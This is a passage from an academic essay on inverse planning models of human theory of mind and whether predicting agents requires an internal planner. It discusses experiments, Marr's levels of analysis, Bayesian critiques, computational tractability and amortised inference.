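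The full model captured some of the finer differences between scenes. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, according to whether a second truck is present and what the student does. With type held constant, the model's predictions for individual scenes had a correlation of 0.28 with people's belief ratings and 0.07 with their desire ratings, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The overall correlation of 0.91 for desires therefore comes almost entirely from differences between the seven types. People's desire ratings varied little within a type, so there was little variation left to explain.

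Baker and colleagues also object that the heuristic needs refitting for every task. It had 10 weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, with different cues. The full model kept the same structure in both, although they refitted its β, which fell from 2.5 to 1.5. In the second experiment the heuristic's correlation with human judgments was still only 0.61, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.83. Overfitting doesn't seem to explain this low score, even with so many weights and only 114 average judgments, because the correlation rose only to 0.66 when Baker and colleagues fitted the heuristic to all the data at once.

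These results are strong evidence against explaining human judgments as a weighted sum of a few motion cues. They are much weaker evidence against cue-based prediction in general, because neither set of experiments tested a trained network, which could learn more complicated mappings than this heuristic's weighted sums.

### Effort, help and teamwork

Infants' expectations fit the same account, at least in direction. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one. In some of the videos, described in MIT's *How badly do you want something*, a red ball had to decide whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a blue cartoon character. The infants expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach. Counting how often it reached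 each goal would not have revealed a preference, as with the puppet that chose crackers and cookies equally often.

Liu and colleagues found this in three experiments, which varied how hard an action was through height, width and the steepness of a slope. A rule about high jumps alone could not explain all three results, so they suggest that infants use a more abstract quantity, such as force. The experiments tested which goal infants expected the agent to choose, but did not compare a model's quantitative predictions with the infants' responses. A stored rule that agents work harder for what they value more would lead to the same expectation.

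*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applies inverse planning to scenes with several agents. It models how an observer decides whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. Helping and hindering are difficult to define by movement, because pushing someone uphill helps only if that person wants to reach the top. The model therefore infers what each agent wants, assuming that each acts more or less rationally given its own model of the others. It matched people's judgments better than a simpler model based on perceptual cues.

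With three agents, the observer also has to work out who is on whose side. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) showed 37 people nine scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for one point, but at least two hunters had to close in together to catch a stag, and they shared its 20 points. People judged who was cooperating with whom and, in a second experiment, predicted the hunters' next moves. The model planned for different possible teams and used Bayes' rule to choose between them. Its inferences closely followed people's. Shum and colleagues argue that varying the layouts made a rule based on surface features less likely to succeed.

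Inverse planning can also form one part of a larger model. In the television game *Split or Steal*, two players secretly choose whether to share a pot of money or try to take it all. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict 20 emotions the players would feel, including guilt, envy and relief. Their model first infers a player's preferences and beliefs from the choice, then compares the result with what the player wanted and expected. Inferring concern for fairness or reputation, as well as a desire for money, improved the predictions for nearly every emotion. The model uses a mapping learned from data to turn the comparisons into named emotions, so the planner accounts for only part of the model's success.

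### Judging interactions without a planner

The maze and food-truck experiments did not compare inverse planning with a trained alternative, but one exists for another kind of judgment. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, built SocialGNN, a graph neural network that judges social interactions in videos without a model of the agents' minds or of how they plan. It represents a scene as a set of items and the links between them.

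A later brain-imaging study, *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, describes the network's input. For each frame of a video, the network receives the position, speed, direction and size of every agent and object, a link between any two that are touching, and the coordinates of walls and landmarks. A program could extract all of this from the picture alone.

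Malik and Isik found that SocialGNN accurately predicted people's judgments of interactions in both animated and natural videos, which earlier visual networks had failed to do. They conclude that people can make complex social judgments without an explicit model of the social and physical world. This result seriously challenges the argument that only inverse planning can explain such judgments. For example, a viewer may see two figures that chase, block or push each other as hostile without knowing what either wants.

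Still, recognising an interaction is simpler than the food-truck task. In the brain-imaging study, for example, viewers sorted relationships into friendly, neutral and adversarial, which an observer can often do from how two figures move. The student's preference for Mexican food, by contrast, concerns a truck that is not in the scene. SocialGNN's success shows that some social judgments do not need a planner, but it does not show whether a similar network could infer false beliefs or predict actions in an unfamiliar layout. The imaging study's title also suggests that the brain does both kinds of computation, since each kind explained neural responses that the other did not.

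### Punishment, shared food and learning by watching

Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied inverse planning to more than movement through mazes. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, told 358 people about imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone performing an invented act, such as "daxing", and punishes it harshly, mildly or not at all. Before and after learning what the authority did, people rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was. In the model, the authority weighs the consequences for itself, the harm to the person punished and how well the punishment fits the offence. The modelled observer works backwards from the authority's choice and revises all four beliefs together.

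Radkani and colleagues tested the model on scenarios they had not used to fit it. The predicted changes in belief correlated with people's at 0.93 for wrongness, 0.96 for bias, 0.76 for justice and 0.32 for selfishness. The correlation for selfishness is low partly because the authority lost nothing by punishing in this study, so its choice revealed little about how selfish it was.

They then applied the model, with its parameters unchanged, to two new studies with 535 and 361 people. These varied whether the authority was an ally or a competitor of the person punished, and whether it stood to gain or lose by punishing. The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 for wrongness, 0.90 for bias, 0.77 for justice and 0.65 for selfishness. For regressions that predicted each judgment directly from the harm done, also fitted only to the first study, the correlations were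 0.70, 0.81, 0.45 and 0.21. This is a fairer comparison than the one with the food trucks, because neither the model nor the regressions were refitted to the new data. The planning model missed some effects. For example, people thought an authority more selfish simply because its decision was unjust.

The model also predicted when people who see the same punishments would come to disagree more. In another experiment, all participants read that an authority had harshly punished daxing four days in a row. When one group started out sure that daxing was wrong and the other sure that the authority was just, they ended up agreeing about both. When the groups started out disagreeing about whether daxing was wrong, they remained two points apart on a seven-point scale and also became about 1.7 points apart over the authority's motives. If people always interpreted harsh punishment the same way,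 both groups would have moved in the same direction.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to what people infer from interactions such as two diners biting the same burrito. Its model adds a penalty for discomfort, which depends on how much an action exposes people to each other and shrinks as their relationship becomes more intimate. Across six experiments with 1,554 people, participants took shared bites as stronger evidence that the diners wanted the food if their relationship was formal. They took them as weaker evidence of intimacy if the diners were very hungry or had no knife nearby, since either would explain why they didn't cut the burrito in two.

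The correlations between the models' predictions and people's judgments were 0.991, 0.987 and 0.988 for the three pairs of experiments. Differences between participants limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.997. These figures are averages over many stories, which smooth out differences between stories. Weights fitted to the food stories also predicted judgments about sharing beds, secrets and unlocked phones, with a correlation of 0.977, which is a more telling result. A simpler model that treated risky contact as a direct cue to intimacy predicted the direction of people's inferences, but not the effects of hunger or a missing knife.

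In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues asked when it is worth watching somebody else. Players in their game had to fetch a treasure chest, and often needed an amulet held by one of several wizards. They did not know which wizard had it, but another character might. Players lost 3 points for each step they took, 5 for approaching a wizard, and 1 for each step they watched another character take. To decide whether to watch, the model simulates what the other character would do under each hypothesis about that character's goal and knowledge, and estimates how soon the character's moves would reveal the right wizard. It then compares the points a player would lose by waiting with the points they would lose by searching.

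Ying and colleagues set all the model's parameters in advance rather than fitting them to people's responses. Across four experiments, the model's predictions had correlations of between 0.90 and 0.95 with the number of steps people spent watching. On a stricter measure that also penalises predictions for being too high or too low overall, the model scored 0.89. Three versions that lacked the reasoning about minds, the weighing of costs, or both scored 0.21 or less.

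Players watched the expert on maps with many wizards, but on a map with few, they watched a novice who was standing near one, because they could learn what they needed from even the novice's next few moves. The model predicted this switch, but in all four experiments people watched more than they should have according to the model, perhaps from curiosity or caution.

### What small worlds can test

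Together, these experiments show that people's judgments depend on the routes an agent did not take, what it could see and what it had done earlier. Models that ignored one of these usually matched those judgments less closely. This is good evidence about what people conclude from a scene, but it does not establish how they reach that conclusion.

A model can closely match people's judgments even when those judgments are wrong. Houlihan and colleagues compared their model with what observers expected the players to feel, but did not measure what the players felt. Baker and colleagues suggest that assuming others are rational may work well when people watch someone walk to lunch, but mislead them in settings where people plan badly.

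In most of the experiments, the researchers also gave people information that an observer would usually have to work out. The maze instructions, for example, said that the circle was intelligent and heading for one of three marked places. Chen and colleagues point out that in everyday life an observer first has to think of what else the agent could have done, and that standard tests skip this step. They used a language model to suggest a few alternative actions for each story and rate each action for reward, effort and risk, so their inverse planning model only had to compare a short list.

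People may need such a short list even in a small world, if there are many ways to reach each goal. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias*, showed 47 people an agent collecting coloured shapes to build one of four products. The map held several copies of each shape, so the agent could build the same product in many ways. A model that considered every plan had a correlation of 0.765 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.916 for a model that favoured plans the agent could finish quickly from its current position. The first model did worst when the agent still had several kinds of shape to collect and therefore many possible plans. The researchers had chosen the tasks to make the two models disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary scenes.

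Their results also show how much averaging people's judgments can inflate a model's fit. The full model's correlation with the group was 0.765, but its correlation with individual people averaged only 0.513. It fit some participants better than the alternative model did, as if they had worked through all the plans, while most seemed to consider only a few. But the alternative model also compares plans by their length, so its better fit is evidence against exhaustive planning, not against planning altogether.

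## What it means for a predictor to contain a planner

A predictor that compares only a few short plans is still planning, but one that has memorised what people usually do could give the same ratings without comparing any. Whether predicting agents requires a planner therefore depends on what counts as having one. "Contains a planner" can mean at least four things:

- (a) Matching a planner's outputs: over a stated range of cases, the predictor gives the answers that a planner would give.
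- (b) Run-time planning: the predictor compares the consequences of alternative actions when it needs the answer.
- (c) Amortised planning: the predictor answers from a learned or stored mapping that approximates a planner's output.
- (d) Knowing a principle about planners: the predictor applies a general statement, such as "agents take the shortest way", without generating a plan.

Matching outputs is a fact about the predictor's answers, and the other three are possible explanations of how it reaches them.

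### A table, a field, a puzzle and a very long list

In the wall-and-gap example, a planner would search the map to find the four route costs (7 steps to A and 9 to B around the wall, 8 and 6 through the gap). Suppose a predictor has no map, only a table of these four costs. When the agent goes around the wall, the predictor can still calculate the same probability of 0.94 for A. It never searches for a route, but it does compare the costs of two routes, so a small part of the planning still happens at run time. If the table instead held the probability of each route under each goal, the predictor would not need this comparison, and the planning would be fully amortised.

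The standard inverse planning model mixes planning with lookup. It plans once for each goal and then looks up every step in the stored policies.

In an open field, the shortest way to anything is a straight line. An observer who knows that people walk straight towards what they want can extend a walker's path to see which bench it reaches. In any open field, this principle lets her do as well as a planner. If somebody builds a wall across the field, people no longer always walk straight towards what they want. They still take the shortest way, but the observer can't use that fact until she knows which way is shortest. She may see it at a glance if there is one wall, but in a maze she would have to compare routes, as a planner does. So the principle can replace a planner only where she can find the shortest way without planning, for example by sight or from memory.

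Someone who remembers the solution to a puzzle she worked out last week is reusing her own planning. If a friend told her the solution, she moves the pieces in the same way, but the friend did the planning. Similarly, a predictor's stored answers may come from its own earlier planning, from a planner that somebody else ran, or from watching many agents who planned. In the last two cases, the predictor may never have planned.

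In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose every reply is stored in advance. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. The machine searches this enormous but finite list for a conversation that begins with whatever the two sides have typed so far, then types the next sentence from it. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence it shows comes from its programmers.

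A lookup table could also solve mazes. Each of the 153 squares in the grid that Baker and colleagues used could be open or walled, which allows about 10⁴⁶ layouts. A table with the best move for every layout, position and goal would match a planner every time without comparing possible moves. Nobody could build a memory that large, so the example provides little evidence about the predictors that exist. But it shows that we can't determine how a system arrives at its answers just from their being correct, even in every possible case.

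### Changing a cost or a wall

Psychologists who study habits have a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing has paid off in the past. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the usual way to distinguish the two, called a revaluation test. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever and then collect food from a tray. They then make the food less attractive, either by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they give the rats the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats cannot learn anything new during the test.

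A rat that works out what pressing leads to should now press less. A rat that relies on a cached value, a single stored number for how good pressing has been, should keep pressing, because that number doesn't record which food pressing produced. After moderate training, rats pressed less. After extensive training on one lever and one food, they kept pressing. With two actions and two foods, even extensively trained rats pressed less. Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by the reliability of each method. Searching through consequences makes good use of limited experience, but errors build up with every step of the search. Cached values take more experience to learn, but then need almost no calculation. In their model, whichever method is less uncertain controls the choice.

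A researcher applies the test to a predictor by changing an obstacle or a cost and checking the next prediction. If an obstacle behind the gap made that route to B 9 steps long, a planner with the new map would give A a probability of 0.59, while the table of four costs would still give 0.94. If somebody corrected the one outdated cost, the table would also give 0.59, because the predictor still compares costs. A table of precomputed probabilities would stay wrong until somebody recalculated them.

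In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues in effect ran this test on human observers. They showed 264 people a map on which an agent commuted two or eight times by the shorter of two routes. Then a new shortcut opened. Of the people who had seen two trips, 94 per cent predicted that the agent would take the shortcut, as did 86 per cent of those who had seen eight. Observers who only extrapolated from past trips would have predicted the old route.

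This is good evidence that people do not just count past actions, but it is weak evidence of run-time planning. The map showed both routes as coloured lines, so people could pick the shorter one by eye and assume that agents take the shortest way. Predictions of the old route are also hard to interpret, because the people who made them may have thought the agent had formed a habit. In a second experiment, which mentioned habits, 51 people judged that a commuter would be more likely to miss the shortcut the longer he had used his usual route, with the probability levelling off at around one half. An observer with an excellent planner could therefore correctly predict the old route if the agent was not planning.

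Nor does adjusting at once prove that a predictor planned. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated systems that store part of the calculation. One of them uses a successor representation, which records, for each place, how often the agent can expect to be in every other place later on. The value of a place is the sum of those expected visits, each multiplied by the reward available there:

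V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward at s′. For example, if M is 0.8 for a café with a reward of 10, and there are no other rewards, the value of s is 8. If the café's reward falls to 2, the value drops to 1.6 immediately, without any search. But if somebody blocks the road to the café, M stays at 0.8 until the agent has travelled the route again.

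In the simulations, this system went straight to a newly placed reward but walked up to a new barrier instead of taking the detour. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports evidence from two experiments that people also adjust more flexibly when rewards change than when the sequence of events changes.

A revaluation test should therefore change the walls as well as the rewards, and require an immediate answer. Russek and colleagues point out that a system can also replay past experience between trials and update its stored values until they match a planner's. This works less well when there is little time for replay or when the situation is truly new. A complete table of the kind Block imagined would pass every version of the test, because it already has an entry for each altered maze.

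### Time, errors and represented alternatives

If a predictor plans when it needs the answer, it should take longer and make more mistakes when the plan is longer. People show this pattern when they plan for themselves. In the Tower of London puzzle, they move coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. *Planning Following Stroke* (2014) reports planning times for 39 people, some of whom had had strokes, on problems they solved at the first attempt. They planned for about 8 seconds when a problem needed few moves, 15 seconds when it needed a moderate number, and 31 seconds when it needed many. They were also more likely to need several attempts at the harder problems. Someone who remembered the solutions would have little reason to think nearly four times as long before starting the longest problems as before the shortest. An equivalent test for a predictor would measure how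 long an observer takes to predict an agent's first step as the agent's best route gets longer.

A flat curve would not rule out planning, however, because people limit how much they plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) describes several ways they may do this, such as dropping a branch that looks unpromising, trying only a few routes, or looking only a certain number of steps ahead. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, discuss a scheme called plan-until-habit, which searches to a limited depth and uses stored values for everything beyond it. A system using this scheme would plan at every decision, but its planning time would stop growing at that depth. A rising curve is ambiguous too, because searching a longer list or reading a more complicated map takes longer whether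 or not any planning follows.

A third test is whether the predictor represents at least two courses of action, since a planner needs alternatives to compare. Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues (2012), in *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind in a Strategic Game*, tracked people's eyes during a two-player game in which they had to reason about the opponent's decisions. The order in which people look at the decision points is evidence of whether they reason forwards from the first decision or backwards from the last.

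A predictor may represent alternatives without working out their consequences, and those alternatives may be goals rather than actions. An inverse planning observer compares goals, such as whether the agent wants A or B, while the planner inside its model of the agent compares actions, such as going around the wall or through the gap. A predictor could weigh A against B using only stored probabilities, so evidence that it represents both goals would support Bayesian inference but not planning. To find a planner, researchers would have to identify representations of possible actions and their consequences, and show that interfering with those representations changes the prediction.

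### The argument from human judgments

The case for an internal planner that starts from the success of inverse planning models can be set out in five steps:

1. Models that call a planner match people's judgments better than models that do not.
2. The best explanation is that people run the process the model runs.
3. So people predict by planning.
4. What makes people good predictors is needed by any good predictor.
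5. So good prediction of agents needs an internal planner.

Premise 1 requires only that a model's answers match people's, because a correlation compares only the answers. It also holds only for the best models that call a planner. In the food-truck experiment, the true-belief and no-cost models both call a planner, but the motion heuristic, which does not, predicted people's judgments about beliefs far better than either.

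Premise 2 is a claim about process, and the conclusion follows only if it means that predictors plan at run time. In 2017, Baker and colleagues did not claim that people do this. They called their account a computational-level theory, which describes the function people compute and not the steps they take. Their program updates every combination of beliefs and desires together, but they suggest that an observer could do the food-truck task in stages. She could assume nothing at first about what the student expects to find, infer from his whole path which food he likes, and then use that to work out what he must have believed when he set out. In 2009, Baker and colleagues also left open whether people apply a theory of rational action or use their own planning mechanisms.

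Some evidence suggests that people skip parts of the process when they can. *Belief Neglect* reports that participants ignored other agents' beliefs when they could predict behaviour without considering them. Ignoring beliefs seemed to be the default, and participants became sensitive to them only after training on a task that required it. People may also combine stored answers with planning, as some programs do. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) uses a neural network to speed up inferences about agents who reason about one another, but keeps a planner in its model of those agents. An observer could similarly use experience to quickly guess someone's goal, and plan only to check the guess.

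Step 3 cannot be stronger than premise 2. If the evidence supports only amortised planning, step 3 should be weakened to the claim that people predict from stored answers resembling a planner's. They might have acquired those answers by watching others, without working out any plans themselves.

Premise 4 is almost a tautology if it means that the predictor's outputs match a planner's, because anyone who correctly predicts an agent that plans well gives the answer a planner would give. If it means that the predictor must plan at run time, then it implies that no other process could make the prediction, and no study of people can establish that. The table of all possible mazes is a counterexample in principle, and the straight-line rule is one in practice, as long as the field is open. Block's argument doesn't support the run-time reading, because it excludes only look-up in a list. He doubts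 that a single kind of information processing lies behind all intelligent behaviour.

The conclusion, like premise 2, is about run-time planning. The argument is persuasive because premises 1 and 4 are easy to accept as claims about outputs, but they are then used to support a claim about process. If every step refers to outputs, the argument shows only that good predictors of planners give planner-like answers. If every step refers to knowing a principle, it shows at most that good predictors need to know that agents are efficient, not how the predictors find the efficient action. If every step refers to run-time planning, premises 2 and 4 both need evidence that a correlation with human judgments cannot provide.

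A defender could argue from the range of cases instead of appealing to people. No predictor of realistic size can store an answer for every layout, so one that is right about nearly all of them must work out some answers when it needs them. This argument does not use premises 1 to 3. The defender would still have to show that working out an answer means comparing actions, rather than applying some rule that takes less computation and happens to hold across those layouts.

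### Planning for somebody else's goal

Even a predictor that plans at run time need not share the goal of the agent it predicts. A colleague who works out that a man at the door will fetch his umbrella does not get up to fetch it herself. A chess player looks for her opponent's best reply so that she can prevent it. Each works out a plan that could guide action, but uses it to predict what someone else will do. To pursue the other person's goal, a predictor would also have to adopt it and act on the plan.

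## What a match with human judgments says about the process behind them

The second premise of the argument from human judgments is that people run the same process as the model whose answers match theirs. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr explained why matching answers do not establish that the processes match. He distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system, using a cash register as his example.

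The computational level covers what the system computes and why. A cash register adds prices, and Marr explains that addition is the right operation because it meets shoppers' expectations of a bill. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods are rung up, or on whether the customer pays for them in one pile or two. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall.

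The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. A cash register that uses Arabic numerals can add the right-hand digits first and carry the surplus to the left, but that procedure wouldn't work with Roman numerals. The implementational level covers the physical parts, such as notched metal wheels or transistors. A customer who checks a thousand receipts can be sure that the machine adds, but she still doesn't know how it carries or whether it has wheels inside.

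The psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a research method called rational analysis in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). The researcher specifies what a mental capacity is for, describes the environment it works in, assumes as little as possible about the mind's limits, and derives the best possible behaviour. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to memory by counting words in newspaper headlines. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and the decline resembled the rate at which people forget. Forgetting may therefore keep the most useful memories easy to recall, but we can't tell from the headlines how the brain does this.

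Inverse planning is a form of Bayesian rational analysis. The observer's task is to recover goals from actions, her environment contains roughly rational agents, and Bayes' rule gives the best inference. In *Meeting in the Dark Room*, Fink and Zednik hold that Bayesian rational analysis answers only computational-level questions.

Baker and colleagues place their food-truck model at this level. They warn that their program, which weighs every combination of belief and desire, could become intractable in more complex settings, and they suggest judging desires and beliefs in turn to reduce the computation. With the 343 combinations of rewards in the 2011 version and, say, ten possible initial beliefs, the joint method weighs 3,430 hypotheses, while one pass over the desires and one over the beliefs would cover only 353.

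The method that needs less computation would not always give the same answer as the other, because the observer starts by treating all the possibilities for the hidden parking spot as equally likely. In the invented example where Korean food was worth 60 to the student, the observer could then explain his walk to the corner only if Mexican food was worth at least 93 to him (ignoring noise in his choices). She would overlook a student who valued Mexican food at 70 but was almost certain of finding it. Researchers could use such scenes to tell the two methods apart, but a high correlation with human judgments over a mixed set of scenes does not distinguish them.

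In 2009, Baker and colleagues also made the stronger suggestion that the mental processes people use to model the world and plan their own actions can work in reverse, to infer the goals behind other people's actions. This claim about process is close to what the second premise requires. The maze ratings do not test it, because they record only people's answers.

### The "as if" reading and its critics

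In *Bayes in the Brain*, Colombo and Seriès (2012) argue that the success of Bayesian models does not show that the brain represents probabilities. They concentrate on perception, where people who both see and touch an object give more weight to whichever sense is more reliable, much as Bayes' rule prescribes. They take such results to show only that people behave as if they were applying the rule, and they regard the models as useful tools for predicting and organising data. On this reading, if a model matches a colleague's guess that the man at the door has forgotten his umbrella, the match shows that she answers as if she had solved his planning problem, but not how she reached her answer.

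Researchers find it hard to stay this cautious. Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, point out that most models in cognitive science describe algorithms, so people are tempted to assume that a Bayesian model that fits the data well describes one too.

Others object that a model that doesn't specify a mechanism has too few constraints. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, criticise work that derives optimal behaviour without drawing on what is known about mental processes or measuring the environment the behaviour is supposed to be adapted to. Bowers and Davis (2012) argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that modellers can adjust their priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the data until almost any behaviour counts as optimal, and that they seldom compare their models with good non-Bayesian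 alternatives.

Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) discuss a case in which an explanation of people's choices depends heavily on one assumption. People see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Logic requires turning over the vowel and the odd number, but many people choose the vowel and the even number. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that this choice is a good way to gather information if vowels and even numbers are both rare in a larger deck, with typical figures of 22 and 27 per cent. A critic can question the second figure, since half of all whole numbers are even. Oaksford and Chater answer that people bring to the task an expectation that serves them well in daily life, where most of the categories they reason about are rare.

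Chater and colleagues replied to Jones and Love in *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011) that hardly anyone holds the view under attack, and that many Bayesian researchers already study mechanisms and environments. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues answered Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians got their beliefs* (2012), where they describe Bayesian inference as a framework for building models. Experiments can refute a particular model but not the framework, just as no experiment refutes calculus. In Xue and Rahnev's summary of this position, the framework explains why cognition is the way it is and makes no testable claim about the underlying algorithms. The reply is a reasonable defence of the models, but it gives up the second premise, because if the models make no claim about the steps people take, their success cannot show that people take the models' steps.

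The criticism that inverse planning models are too flexible is only partly fair. Baker and colleagues did fit the noise parameter β to people's answers, but they gave the true-belief and no-cost models the same freedom. The best β for the true-belief model was 9.0 in the first food-truck experiment and 0.25 in the second, yet the model still matched people's answers much less well than the full model in both. Radkani and colleagues and Ying and colleagues went further and tested models whose parameters they had fixed beforehand. The data are therefore evidence that people's judgments depend on the agent's beliefs and costs, among other things, but they are much weaker evidence about the steps people take to reach those judgments.

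A realist would answer that a model which keeps succeeding in new cases must share some internal structure with the people it matches, because otherwise its success would be a coincidence. The second food-truck experiment fits this argument. Baker and colleagues had not developed their model to infer where hidden carts were, but they reasoned that it should be able to do so if it had captured how people understand minds. The model handled the new task with the same division into percepts, beliefs, desires and plans.

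This is good evidence that people keep track of what an agent sees, believes and wants as separate things that they can recombine. It is weaker evidence that they use an internal planner, because different algorithms can give the same answers even on new cases. The hidden-cart results count against the idea that people rely on a short list of remembered scenes, but a learned rule for estimating good routes could replace the planner while the rest of the structure stayed the same.

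Zednik and Jäkel (2016), in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, take a position between the two readings. They argue that a computational-level model narrows the search for an algorithm but does not reveal it. Researchers start from the model and use rules of thumb to find algorithms they can test. For example, they may borrow a method from machine learning or statistics that approximates the same function, then modify it to fit existing findings in psychology and neuroscience. Baker and colleagues do this when they suggest that a deep network could learn to give fast, approximate answers to routine questions about other people's minds. Zednik and Jäkel consider the strategy productive but not guaranteed to succeed, and the hypotheses it generates need their own evidence.

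### Computations that take too long

In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij offers a way to rule out some theories without an experiment. She argues that people cannot be computing a function that no brain could compute in a reasonable time, so a theory that attributes such a function to them must be wrong, at least about the range of cases it covers.

Some computations slow down much more than others as the problem grows. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare a method that takes n² steps with one that takes 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. For an input of size 20, the first takes 4 milliseconds and the second 10.5 seconds. At size 50, the first takes 25 milliseconds and the second more than 350 years. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a general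 method whose steps grow only as a fixed power of n, such as n². Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Mark Blokpoel, a cognitive scientist, asked whether goal inference is one of these problems. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) first shows that the three maze models, M1, M2 and M3, are all tractable. In each model, an action depends on only one current goal or subgoal, so a program can work along the path step by step without comparing every possible sequence of goals.

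But people often have several goals at once. In Blokpoel's example, a mother watches her son search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and happily eat a chocolate bar, and she infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. He may also have been avoiding a request to tidy his room. Blokpoel extended the model to cover multiple goals and proved that the extended version is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle already known to be NP-hard into a goal-inference problem. Each goal is either present or absent, and each action is possible only if at least one of up to three conditions holds, for example that the boy is hungry, wants something sweet, or does not want to tidy his room. Finding a set of goals that makes all the observed actions possible then amounts to solving the puzzle.

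Since people do make such inferences quickly, Blokpoel looked for features of everyday situations that might make them easier. Blokpoel and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, analysed five:

- |A|, the number of actions the observer sees;
- a, the number of different actions possible at each point;
- |G|, the number of goals she has to infer;
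- g, the number of values each goal can take, such as none, slight or great hunger;
- 1 − p, the probability that the most likely explanation is wrong, which is low when the behaviour is unambiguous.

Zeppi and Blokpoel report four results from the analysis:

| What stays small | Is the inference fast? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, possible actions and number of goals | No |
| Observed actions, possible actions and values per goal | No |
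| Number of goals and values per goal | Yes |
| Ambiguity and values per goal | Yes |

A short observation does not help, because even a single action can depend on a great many goals. If there are |G| goals and each can take g values, there are g^|G| combinations. Ten goals with two values each give 1,024 combinations, while fifty give about 10¹⁵. Three goals with a thousand values each give a billion, so having few goals does not by itself keep the number of combinations small.

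Both favourable results require g to be small, and it is unclear what would keep it small in daily life. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki suggests that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and therefore easier to understand. Such processes could limit what people do and make their behaviour less ambiguous, but Zeppi and Blokpoel found none that clearly limits the range of goals an observer has to consider. The problem is worse for a model that plans. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that such a model has to simulate plans for each possible goal, and that the set of goals may be infinite.

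Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* that assuming people only approximate the ideal answer, a common response to intractability, is not a general solution. Finding an explanation that is merely close to the most probable one can be NP-hard too, under several meanings of "close". Kwisthout and van Rooij make the same point about Bayesian computations with unrestricted inputs in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*. An approximation can still be fast in the situations people meet, but the theorist then has to say what those situations have in common. Blokpoel adds that if people use an approximation, it describes their thinking better than the original model does, so the theorist should state and test the approximation instead.

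These results show that the full model cannot be the general method by which people understand each other, unless everyday situations are limited in the right ways. People may still have been able to run it in the maze experiments, which had only three possible goals. The results also do not distinguish run-time planning from amortised planning. Blokpoel's networks already contain the probability of each action given the goals, so his analysis counts only the work of searching through the goals, which an observer with a perfect memory for policies would also have to do. Planning requires additional computation, and this is where stored policies could save the observer the most work, although Baker and colleagues note that modern approximate programs can solve some POMDPs with millions of states.

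### The same judgments from stored answers

Amortised inference avoids repeated work by storing the results of earlier inferences and reusing them to answer related questions. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, looked for signs that people do this, using a task with a simple chain of command. They told 146 people that an enemy was trying to bribe military officers. The general at the top would defect with probability 0.5, and every other officer with probability 0.7 if his superior defected and 0.3 if his superior stayed loyal. People then learned what some of the officers had done and judged whether another had defected.

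Suppose that both of an officer's subordinates have defected. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.84 that he has defected too. If the general's other direct subordinate has also defected, the probability that the general has defected is 0.80, and one way to calculate it uses the 0.84 from the first question. Someone who answered 0.70 to the first question and reused that answer would carry the error into the second and get 0.76.

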